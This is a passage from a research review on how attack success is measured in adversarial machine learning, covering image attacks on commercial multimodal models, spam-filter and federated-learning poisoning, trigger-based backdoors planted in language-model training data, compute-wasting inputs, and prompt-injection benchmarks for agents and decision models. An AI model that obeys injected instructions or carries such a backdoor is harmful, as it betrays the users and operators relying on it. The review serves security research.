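The usual cut-off is 0.5 for both goals, so a targeted attack has to get the subject right but not the details. An untargeted attack can succeed even when the description is still related to the original picture. The untargeted test is therefore lenient, much like counting an attack as successful when a husky is labelled as a malamute.

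The rule that targeted attacks can't succeed more often than untargeted ones doesn't strictly hold here either. A classifier gives one label, but a description can mention both the original subject and the target, and a judge might rate it as similar to both.

### Both goals on the same commercial models

In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targeted and indiscriminate attacks on four commercial models, with a budget of 16/255 and a cut-off of 0.5. They compared their method, MPCAttack, with several earlier ones, including the much weaker AnyAttack. One test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs from the NIPS competition, and the other used photographs from Flickr30K, a collection with human-written captions.

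| Victim and images | MPCAttack, untargeted | MPCAttack, targeted | AnyAttack, untargeted | AnyAttack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ImageNet | 99.2% | 88.0% | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, ImageNet | 98.7% | 78.4% | 13.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.0, ImageNet | 97.6% | 78.9% | 12.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5, ImageNet | 66.7% | 8.2% | 42.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, Flickr30K | 54.5% | 24.8% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
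| GPT-4o, Flickr30K | 61.8% | 23.2% | 16.9% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.0, Flickr30K | 38.0% | 12.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5, Flickr30K | 65.2% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 1.8% |

On the ImageNet photographs, the attacker could usually spoil GPT-5's description and usually also choose what replaced it. The same method spoiled two thirds of Claude 3.5's descriptions but steered only about one in twelve to the target. If testers had published only the untargeted results, Claude 3.5 would have looked about a third less vulnerable than GPT-5, even though targeted attacks succeeded over ten times as often on GPT-5.

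On Flickr30K, Claude 3.5 was the most vulnerable of the four models to untargeted attacks but only the third most vulnerable to targeted ones. An owner choosing between Claude 3.5 and GPT-5 on this evidence would need to know whether the likely attacker wants any wrong description or a particular one.

The goal also changes which attack looks best. On Claude 3.5 with Flickr30K images, AnyAttack had a higher untargeted rate (55.4%) than two newer methods, M-Attack (51.6%) and FOA-Attack (53.6%). But its targeted rate was 1.8%, compared with 8.9% for M-Attack and 11.7% for FOA-Attack.

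Part of the untargeted rate may come from how testers judged the descriptions. For Flickr30K, Li and colleagues compared the victim's description with the human captions instead of with its own description of the original. They suggest that rates were lower on this collection because a model's description may leave out things the captions mention. That could explain the lower targeted rates, but such omissions should have raised the untargeted rates, because a poor match with the original captions counts as a success in that test. This may have happened with AnyAttack, whose untargeted rate rose on all four models.

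A simple control would show how much of an untargeted rate comes from ordinary variation in wording. Testers would have the victim model describe the unaltered image and count how often that description fails the similarity test. This could matter most for Claude 3.5, where AnyAttack appeared to cause many errors but almost never produced the target.

### How similar is similar enough?

An attack's measured success rate can depend as much on the cut-off for counting a success as on the attack itself. Yuan and colleagues tested their targeted method, FRA-Attack, on newer models and reported its success rate at four cut-offs. They used 1,000 pairs of images and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

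| Victim | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

Yuan and colleagues also tested three of these models with extended reasoning switched on, which made little difference. At 0.5 the rates were 46.1% for GPT-5.4, 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. At 0.9 they were 3.3%, 15.0% and 4.6%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before the model starts to reason, so further reasoning can't recover the original picture.

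No single cut-off suits every attack. An attacker who wants a photograph of a street to pass as a photograph of a dog only needs the model to report a dog, so 0.5 may be reasonable. An attacker who needs the model to report a particular number of people, or the words on a sign, can't rely even on a score above 0.9, because the judge's instructions are to ignore fine details.

A cut-off of 0.3 is probably too low for a targeted test. Four weak attacks almost never succeeded on the commercial models at 0.5, but their success rates reached as much as 9% at 0.3. Some of those successes may be chance resemblances between two pictures.

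One open model, Gemma 3 27B, gave stranger results. The weak attacks succeeded on it 54% to 68% of the time at a cut-off of 0.3, and 9% to 16% at 0.5. At 0.9, one of them succeeded 10.0% of the time, slightly more than FRA-Attack's 9.5%. Perhaps Gemma described different pictures in similar ways, or the judge treated its descriptions oddly. FRA-Attack's 28.0% at the usual cut-off is therefore hard to read as evidence that it controlled the model.

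The cut-off can also change which attack comes first. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRA-Attack beat an earlier method, M-Attack-V2, by 67.4% to 65.9% at a cut-off of 0.5, but lost to it by 45.5% to 48.6% at 0.7. Yuan and colleagues describe the order of the methods as consistent across cut-offs, which is mostly true.

The researchers also ran a check that relied less on the judge's scores. A language model picked up to three key nouns from the description of the target image, and they looked for those nouns in the description of the altered image. GPT-5.4's descriptions of images altered with FRA-Attack contained at least one of the nouns 73% of the time, most of them 52% of the time and all of them 20% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 92%, 76% and 28%. The attack often got the target's general subject into the description, but much less often got in everything that mattered in the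 target image.

### Damaged images

High untargeted rates may also result from how transfer is tested. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that transfer tests commonly accept any wrong output and allow a budget of 16/255. A change that large may damage parts of the picture that any model needs, so several models could fail on the same image even if they shared no particular weakness. The paper gives ordinary PGD, an attack without special features for transfer, as an example.

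They propose four stricter tests:

- Untargeted attacks with a budget of 4/255, which they treat as the main test.
- Targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, because general damage is unlikely to produce one chosen label. They also tried targeted attacks at 4/255, but most succeeded almost none of the time, so they don't recommend that as a main test.
- Transfer between a defended and an undefended network of the same design, to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the defence.
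- Tests restricted to inputs that every system in the comparison gets right before the attack.

Their own results suggest that damage is only part of the explanation. With a budget of 4/255, a simple attack transferred 80.4% of the time on average between defences that clean up an image before classifying it. The defences in this test shared a classifier. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't enough by itself to make transfer easy, because attacks built on the weaker cleaning methods transferred poorly to stronger ones.

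In an earlier control, Liu and colleagues added random noise to their 100 photographs. The noise caused far fewer errors than their attacks did and never produced a target label on any of the five networks. But random noise is a weak test of the objection, because a change can damage the important parts of a picture without looking like random noise.

The objection is strongest for Claude 3.5. If AnyAttack did little except damage the ImageNet photographs, then damage and variation in wording could explain much of MPCAttack's 66.7% untargeted rate on that model. They could hardly explain its 99.2% rate on GPT-5, where AnyAttack reached 7.6%. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues ran each earlier method with its original settings, so the changes to the images may have differed in size.

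An attacker who only wants errors can succeed by damaging the picture, provided that people can still recognise it. The objection is therefore mainly to what researchers conclude from the errors. An untargeted success at 16/255 shows that the model failed on that image, but it is weak evidence that two models share a flaw.

### What newer attacks changed

General damage does not easily explain why a model would describe the picture the attacker chose, so the recent targeted results are harder to dismiss. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in August 2026. They compared their method, IAU-FOA, with MPCAttack on the same 1,000 pairs of images and counted a similarity of at least 0.5 as success.

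| Victim | MPCAttack, targeted | IAU-FOA, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% |

On six slightly older commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% and MPCAttack 58.9%.

In the earlier tests, MPCAttack steered GPT-5 88.0% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 8.2% of the time, but here it did far better on Claude Opus 5 than on any version of GPT-5.6. The two studies used different target pictures, prompts and substitutes, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. The reversal still suggests that a low targeted rate on one model is weak evidence of a low rate on its successors.

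Rates from different studies sometimes agree closely. Yuan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both ran M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Although they used different sets of substitutes, they measured 37.9% and 38.3%, respectively, on GPT-5.4, and 62.9% and 63.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Untargeted attacks transferred easily between models, but attacks aimed at a chosen label did not until researchers began to combine several substitute models. Attacks aimed at a chosen output still tend not to transfer when they are built on a single substitute. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three substitutes with one, FRA-Attack's success rate on 100 pairs of images was 6% against GPT-5.4, 14% against Gemini 3 Flash and 23% against Claude Opus 4.6.

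The improvement does not extend to very small changes either. Averaged over the same three models, FRA-Attack succeeded 60.0% of the time with a budget of 16/255, 28.3% with 8/255 and 4.0% with 4/255. Slightly blurring the altered image also cut its success rate, to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4. IAU-FOA held up better against a different set of six defences, including JPEG compression and median filtering, which reduced its average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 68.8% on 100 pairs.

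The improvement is also mainly in getting the subject right. Jia and colleagues report success only at the 0.5 cut-off, with an average similarity of 0.54 on the five newest models. FRA-Attack had almost the same average similarity on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but produced a near-identical description there only 5.2% of the time. IAU-FOA's scores may be spread differently, but its 66.7% success rate is probably a poor guide to how often an attacker could control the details of a description.

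## Experiments that poison training data or deny service

Poisoned training data can affect every input the model later processes, whereas an attacker who alters images has to alter each new one separately. Poisoning therefore suits an attacker who wants the whole system to fail as well as one who wants a single mistake. These goals call for different experiments, since a test for one can miss the other.

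### Two attacks on SpamBayes

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested targeted and indiscriminate attacks on the SpamBayes filter in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that the filter retrains regularly on incoming mail and learns the attacker's messages as spam. They also assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over its headers. Retraining raises the spam scores of words in the attacker's messages, which is enough to make the filter block legitimate mail, and slightly lowers the scores of words left out of them.

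SpamBayes gives each word a score, which before some smoothing is

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of good messages that do. It combines the scores of the most telling words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message is good up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between.

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 good ones, and a colleague's surname appears in ten of the good ones and none of the spam, so the surname's score is 0. After the filter learns from 100 attack messages containing the surname, the surname appears in about 2% of spam and 0.2% of good mail, and its score is about 0.91. The scores of common words change much less. A word in half of the good mail and a tenth of the spam would go from 0.17 to only 0.19.

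Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by sending as many words as possible, which Nelson and colleagues called a dictionary attack. In a focused attack, an attacker who wants to block one expected message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, sends just the words likely to be in it.

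The main dictionary test used 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on the energy company Enron's email. Adding 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, built from a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size because it is a share of messages, not words. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

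For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 good messages at random as targets and sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 (6% of the original messages, though the paper says 16%). When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in a target, the filter changed the target's label 60% of the time.

The Berkeley group later repeated both attacks on smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with 1% of the training mail poisoned. The table shows how the attacks affected good mail.

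| Attack | Good mail tested | Labelled good | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All kinds | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | All kinds | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | All kinds | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | All kinds | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Focused, 30% of words guessed | The target only | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | The target only | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
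| Focused, 90% guessed | The target only | 0% | 21% | 79% |

The dictionary attack is aimed at availability, but it can also help a spammer who only wants advertisements to arrive, because a victim who stops using the filter will see all the spam.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each message before the filter learns from it. The defence trains one copy of the filter with the message and one without, tests both on a sample of other mail, and rejects the message if the copy trained with it makes many more errors. In a small test it caught every dictionary attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because they harm one future message that isn't in the sample. In the later experiments it caught between 7% and 25% of focused messages, depending on how many words the attacker had guessed. When the attacker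 knew every word, the filter still labelled only 21% of the targets as good.

### Three goals and how researchers measure them

Researchers now generally test poisoning attacks for one of three goals.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Errors on ordinary inputs of every kind | Fall in accuracy on an ordinary test set |
| Targeted poisoning | A wrong label for one unaltered input chosen in advance | Share of attempts in which that input gets the wrong label |
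| Backdoor | A chosen output whenever the input contains a trigger | Share of inputs with the trigger that produce it, alongside accuracy on ordinary inputs |

"Targeted" here refers mainly to the choice of input, although in many experiments the attacker also chooses which wrong label the model should give. The attacker usually chooses a backdoor's output, but can add the trigger to any input. Some backdoors use a natural feature as the trigger, such as a striped background behind a car, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input.

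Overall accuracy can reveal general degradation, but not an attack on a single chosen image or a backdoor. Misclassifying one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, less than the ordinary difference between two training runs. The attacker's chosen image may not be in the test set. A backdoor can work every time without affecting accuracy, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

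An attacker who wants a backdoor has a reason to keep the model's accuracy high, because an owner who notices a drop may retrain the model. Backdoor experiments therefore report high accuracy on ordinary inputs as a success for the attacker, though it would count as a failure in experiments on general degradation.

### Degradation and backdoors in federated learning

Federated learning lets many parties train one model without sharing their data. Researchers have extensively studied attacks on it, both those that degrade the model's general performance and those that plant backdoors. A server sends the current model to some or all of the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes, which the server combines, usually by averaging. Google has used this method to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard, Gboard.

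In federated learning, a hostile client can train on bad data (data poisoning) or send the server arbitrary changes to the model (model poisoning). In *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks of both kinds against 17 defences. Most of the model-poisoning attacks aimed to make the model worse in general, while most of the data-poisoning attacks aimed to make it produce a chosen output. The table gives some results for CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences and several training set-ups.

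| Attack | Goal | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.2% | Not applicable |
| Random noise sent as changes | General degradation | 50.3% | Not measured |
| ALIE, small coordinated changes | General degradation | 70.1% | Not measured |
| Label flipping | Chosen wrong label | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| BadNets | Backdoor | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Model replacement | Backdoor | 63.4% | 57.3% |

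Label flipping and BadNets left the model with almost the same accuracy, but BadNets succeeded about eight times as often. An owner who checked only accuracy would have thought both attacks nearly harmless.

The best defence also depended on the attacker's goal. On the MNIST digits, some rules for combining the clients' changes protected accuracy but did little against attacks that aimed for a chosen output, and others did the reverse.

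| How the server combines changes | Accuracy under model poisoning | Success rate of backdoors and label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Norm clipping, which limits the size of each change | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Bulyan, which keeps changes close to the others | 56.4% | 27.8% |
| FLTrust, which compares changes with the server's own, computed on clean data | 92.0% | 18.8% |

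Norm clipping did better than Bulyan against general degradation but worse against backdoors, so the choice between them would have depended on which attack was tested. Bulyan also left accuracy lower than plain averaging did. FLTrust did well against both attacks, but it needs a server with its own clean data.

Attacks degraded overall performance more when the server combined clients' changes after every training step, but most backdoors worked better when clients trained for longer before sending their changes. An experiment that uses only one of these training methods therefore tends to favour one attack goal.

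### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that researchers had exaggerated the danger of attacks that degrade a model generally by assuming that the attacker controlled too many clients, usually 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the devices.

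They studied only general degradation, partly because it could go unnoticed for a long time. A company whose model is 80% accurate may have no way of knowing that the model would have reached 85% without the attack.

With plain averaging and realistic numbers of attackers, the damage was often small. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. On a set of shopping records, data poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and model poisoning by 9. The results for handwritten characters are unclear, because the paper reports a 10-point drop from model poisoning in its introduction and a drop of about 2 points from the same attack later. With simple defences such as norm clipping, accuracy fell by less than one point in most cases, even when the attacker controlled 1% of clients.

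These losses are small mainly because the server uses only a few clients in each round. If it picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all clients are hostile, about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues may also have understated the damage by the way they measured it. They compared the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, with and without the attack. A model that reached 83% and then collapsed after a poisoned round would still score 83%. This measure is reasonable if the server can recognise and keep the model's best version, but it doesn't capture how well the service works throughout training.

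Their conclusion that federated learning is "highly robust in practice" applies to general degradation and can't be extended to backdoors, especially as norm clipping, one of the lightweight defences they recommend, hardly reduced the success of backdoors and label flipping in the 2025 benchmark. However, every client took part in every round of that benchmark, so its success rates are probably a poor prediction for a service with millions of phones.

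Research on backdoors also suffers from unrealistic assumptions. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, that these assumptions, along with differing set-ups and errors in code, have made it hard to compare attacks or judge how they would work in practice.

### Easy and hard targets

Targeted poisoning has a different measurement problem, because the success rate depends heavily on which input the attacker chose. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured the variation that an average success rate hides. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and tried to make a network give each image each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 900 combinations. They trained eight networks for each combination. The attacker could slightly alter 1% of the training images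 but could not change their labels or the test image.

The average success rate was 78.94%, but this describes few of the individual targets well. The attack succeeded on all eight networks in 58.67% of cases and on fewer than 40% of the networks in 17.44%.

Xu and colleagues then tried to predict which images would be hard to poison. They trained 100 networks on clean data, each for 40 passes, and recorded how often the networks labelled each image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the planes that the networks recognised most consistently, and 93.83% of the time on those they recognised least consistently.

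Some of those successes may not have needed poisoning. Later in the analysis, Xu and colleagues dropped 1,135 of 9,000 image-label combinations because a clean network already gave the image the label the attacker wanted. If the comparison of planes included such cases, the success rate for the easy images is too high.

The gap also depends on how much data the attacker can poison. When the attacker altered 1% of the training data, attacks on pictures of dogs succeeded 96.3% of the time for consistently recognised images and 98.8% for inconsistently recognised ones. When the attacker altered 0.1%, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. The measure didn't work reliably on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test on that dataset, the attack succeeded more often on the most consistently recognised images (65.6% of attempts) than on the least (25.0%). Xu and colleagues think their networks had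 too few examples of each class to learn the classes well.

They recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets. This makes sense for an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified, such as a photograph of their own face. But an attacker who would accept any of several targets can pick an easy one, so the owner of a system should pay more attention to the easy images, which Xu and colleagues suggest protecting first.

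### Backdoors from a fixed number of documents

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned pages. Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

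Researchers tried to make models write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments.

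The experiment measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share.

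SpamBayes offers a rough analogy for why a trigger might work this way. If a word appears only in attack messages, its smoothed score depends on the number of those messages, and adding ordinary mail doesn't dilute it. In a dictionary attack, the words also appear in good mail, so the attacker needs more messages to poison a larger inbox. Language models are much more complicated than word counts, but there is still no reason to assume that 250 documents could make a large model worse at everything. Souly and colleagues didn't test that.

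They chose gibberish largely because they could measure it without further training. It is also an undemanding goal, because almost any nonsense will do. They tested two more specific behaviours in smaller experiments:

- Switching from English to German after a trigger. They started from a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with poisoned text. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor was precise, in that the model rarely changed language without the trigger or after a similar-looking one.
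- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger. They added poisoned examples when fine-tuning two chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. For the Llama model, increasing the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These experiments suggest that the pattern isn't limited to gibberish, but neither shows that 250 documents in the original training text would be enough to produce the behaviour it tested. The language-switch experiment didn't train a model from scratch, and the harmful requests were added during fine-tuning, where an attacker would need access to a much smaller and more closely controlled dataset.

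Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, and the rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They leave open whether more complicated behaviours, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in certain circumstances, need more poisoned documents.

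The gibberish attack, usually called denial of service, denies service only when the trigger is present. An attacker could put the trigger on a web page to stop other people's models from summarising it. Someone who never encountered the trigger would notice nothing wrong, so in that respect the attack is closer to the focused attack on SpamBayes than to the dictionary attack.

### Attacks on computing time

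An attacker can stall a system without poisoning its training data or causing wrong answers, for example by making a spam filter process too many images. In 2021 Shumailov and others described sponge examples, inputs designed to use as much energy or time as possible. A language model needs more computation when its input breaks into more word fragments or its output is longer, so strange strings of characters can take much more computation than ordinary sentences of the same length. Their attacks increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. In a test on Microsoft's online translation service, the response time rose from about a millisecond to about six seconds.

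In 2025 Kumar and others tested OverThink, an attack on models that reason at length before answering. It hides a difficult but irrelevant puzzle in text that the model will read, such as a web page, so that the model works on the puzzle as well as the user's question. The attack increased the amount of reasoning by up to 18 times on one set of questions and up to 46 times on another, and the answers generally remained correct.

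Neither robust accuracy nor the usual attack success rate would reveal such an attack. Testers have to measure the time, energy or output length of each request and compare it with what similar requests normally need. They also have to say whom the attack harms. A model that takes 46 times as long may cost its owner a lot of money, but other users will notice a delay only if the attacker sends enough requests to use up the spare capacity.

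### Has availability had less attention?

Evasion research probably hasn't measured denial of service. Benchmarks such as RobustBench count wrong labels but don't measure how long a model takes to produce a label. They also alter each image separately and don't test what it would take to stop a service from working, although low robust accuracy could still worry someone who fears sabotage.

In research on poisoning, by contrast, the Berkeley group was already testing general degradation in 2008. Eight of the 15 attacks in the 2025 benchmark of federated learning were model-poisoning attacks, most of them meant to lower overall accuracy, and most of the defences in that benchmark also came from work on general degradation. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues found no earlier work on data poisoning designed specifically to degrade a federated model, even though data poisoning needs less access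 to the clients' devices than model poisoning.

Denial of service was the least common of the four objectives of attacks on AI agents in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues. Researchers have therefore studied attacks on availability less in work on evasion and agents, but not in work on federated learning.

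## Tests of language models that make decisions and use tools

Researchers who test AI agents have to define an attacker's objective in a way that a program or a judge can check. Most of their tests use prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that a language model will read while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's email when one message contains an instruction to forward all the others to a stranger. The model receives both the request and the messages as text, and has no reliable way to tell which instructions to follow.

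These tests usually give the attacker a specific goal. With an image classifier, testers can count every label except the right one as an error. An agent's failures are harder to identify because it can complete a task in many acceptable ways. It also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it, so counting all its failures would mix ordinary errors with the attacker's successes. A goal such as getting money into the attacker's account is easier to check and is rarely met by accident.

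### AgentDojo's two measures of success

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings for agents: an office workspace, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals and combined them into 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated world. The researchers chose this over using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

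They report two main results for agents under attack:

- Targeted attack success rate: the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Utility under attack: the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly, with no harmful side effects.

Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes subtract utility under attack from 100% and call the result the untargeted attack success rate. They also suggest reading utility under attack as a measure of resistance to denial of service. They count an agent as failing the user if it pays the user's bill but also pays the attacker. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, as with classifiers.

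The untargeted rate includes tasks the agent would have failed without an attack. If an agent completes 66% of tasks without an attack and 50% with one, its untargeted rate is 50%, but the attack accounts for only about 16 points of that. Most of the 2024 agents lost between 10 and 25 points of utility under attack.

The test results are also imperfect evidence about denial of service, because the attacks tried to make the agent do something extra, and any damage to the user's task was a by-product. An attacker who wanted the task to fail would write a different injection and would probably do better. Some defences could help that attacker. One defence in the 2024 tests stops the agent whenever a detector finds an injection, which protects the user's money and data but lets an attacker stop the agent by planting an injection that the detector will find.

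In 2024, the most successful version of the main attack achieved its goal against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Success varied widely between goals. Attacks in the workplace chat setting succeeded in 92% of cases, while one of the travel goals was never achieved.

Attacks with the same goals succeed much less often against newer models. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. With a single attempt, attacks using AgentDojo's original goals succeeded between 0% and 2.2% of the time. With three attempts, at least one succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases. Part of the fall since 2024 may come from weaker attacks, because Gong and colleagues inserted bare instructions without the surrounding persuasive text that had worked on GPT-4o.

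### Forcing every wrong answer

Some language models, called decision models, can only choose an answer from a menu supplied by the operator. A company might use one to send complaints to the right team, or to decide whether a password found in public code is real. Because the menu is fixed, testers can again use the distinction they use for classifiers, between attacks that cause any wrong answer and attacks that cause a specific one chosen by the attacker.

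In *JevBreak* (October 2026), Birur, Kumar and colleagues tested seven models, including two versions of TypeSafe's JEV and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. They took 240 records from 16 tasks and tried to force every wrong answer on every record, which gave 990 pairs of a record and a target answer. They work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor that is part of the software company Anaconda, so their employer has a commercial interest in showing that such models are vulnerable.

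The attacker could add text to one part of the evidence but couldn't change the original evidence, the question or the menu. The models return a probability for each answer, and the attack used these probabilities to improve the added text over up to 256 queries. Successful attacks needed a median of 17 to 72 queries, depending on the model.

Birur and colleagues define three measures that matter here:

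- Targeted success: the share of pairs in which the attacker obtained the chosen wrong answer, counting only records that the model answered correctly before the attack.
- Full control: the share of initially correct records on which the attacker could obtain every wrong answer, using a separate attack for each.
- Accuracy under attack: the share of all 240 records that the model answered correctly at first and on which the attacker could not force any wrong answer.

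The last of these can be used to calculate how often the attacker could force at least one wrong answer. JEV 1.14 answered 238 records correctly and still answered 95 of them correctly under every attack, so the attacker could force an error on the other 143, or 60%. The "some wrong answer" column below gives this percentage for each model.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Some wrong answer | The chosen wrong answer | Every wrong answer | Accuracy under attack |
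|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 60% | 31.6% | 20.2% | 39.6% |
| JEV 1.13 | 98.3% | 65% | 36.6% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 88% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 10.8% |
| clef | 95.4% | 91% | 69.1% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 91% | 78.9% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 98% | 88.2% | 77.2% | 1.7% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |

The same attacks on JEV 1.14 therefore have a success rate of 60%, 32% or 20%, depending on what the attacker needs. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. An attacker could cause some error in clef and decider-4b about equally often, but had full control of decider-4b on 58.5% of records and of clef on 37.6%. Clef was more vulnerable than strands-2B to a chosen wrong answer but slightly less vulnerable to full control.

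Whether a change to a system looks minor or substantial can also depend on the measure used. When Birur and colleagues attacked gpt-6-luna through an ordinary chat interface instead, targeted success fell from 88.2% to 76.5% and full control from 77.2% to 45.2%. Accuracy under attack rose only from 1.7% to 7.5%, so an owner worried about errors of any kind would have gained little. The two interfaces differ in several ways, including whether they report probabilities, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

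These figures also depend on the strength of the attack. When Birur and colleagues added fixed texts without tailoring them to the record, the chosen wrong answer appeared 6.3% to 33.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% to 99.4% for the tailored attack. The tailored attack may also have missed some errors, since it stopped when it was no longer making progress.

An attack that doesn't produce the outcome the attacker wants can still do harm. Operators often accept a model's answer automatically if its confidence is high enough and send the rest to human reviewers. Failed attacks pushed confidence below a threshold of 0.85 in 66% to 91% of the targeted decisions that had been above it. An attacker who can't choose the outcome could use this to overload the reviewers, which would be a successful attack on the system's availability rather than its integrity.

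### Why the length of the menu matters

Full control of the two JEV models was about 20% overall, but this average describes hardly any of the menus.

| Wrong answers on the menu | JEV 1.14 | JEV 1.13 | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 30 (27%) | 9 of 29 (31%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| 2 | 21 of 44 (48%) | 24 of 44 (55%) | 37 of 43 (86%) |
| 3 or 4 | 17 of 59 (29%) | 18 of 59 (31%) | 46 of 54 (85%) |
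| 5 or more | 2 of 105 (2%) | 1 of 105 (1%) | 66 of 103 (64%) |
| All menus | 48 of 238 (20%) | 52 of 237 (22%) | 176 of 228 (77%) |

Nearly all the cases in which the attacker had full control came from menus with fewer than six options. On longer menus, the attacker had full control of JEV 1.14 on two of 105 records and of JEV 1.13 on one.

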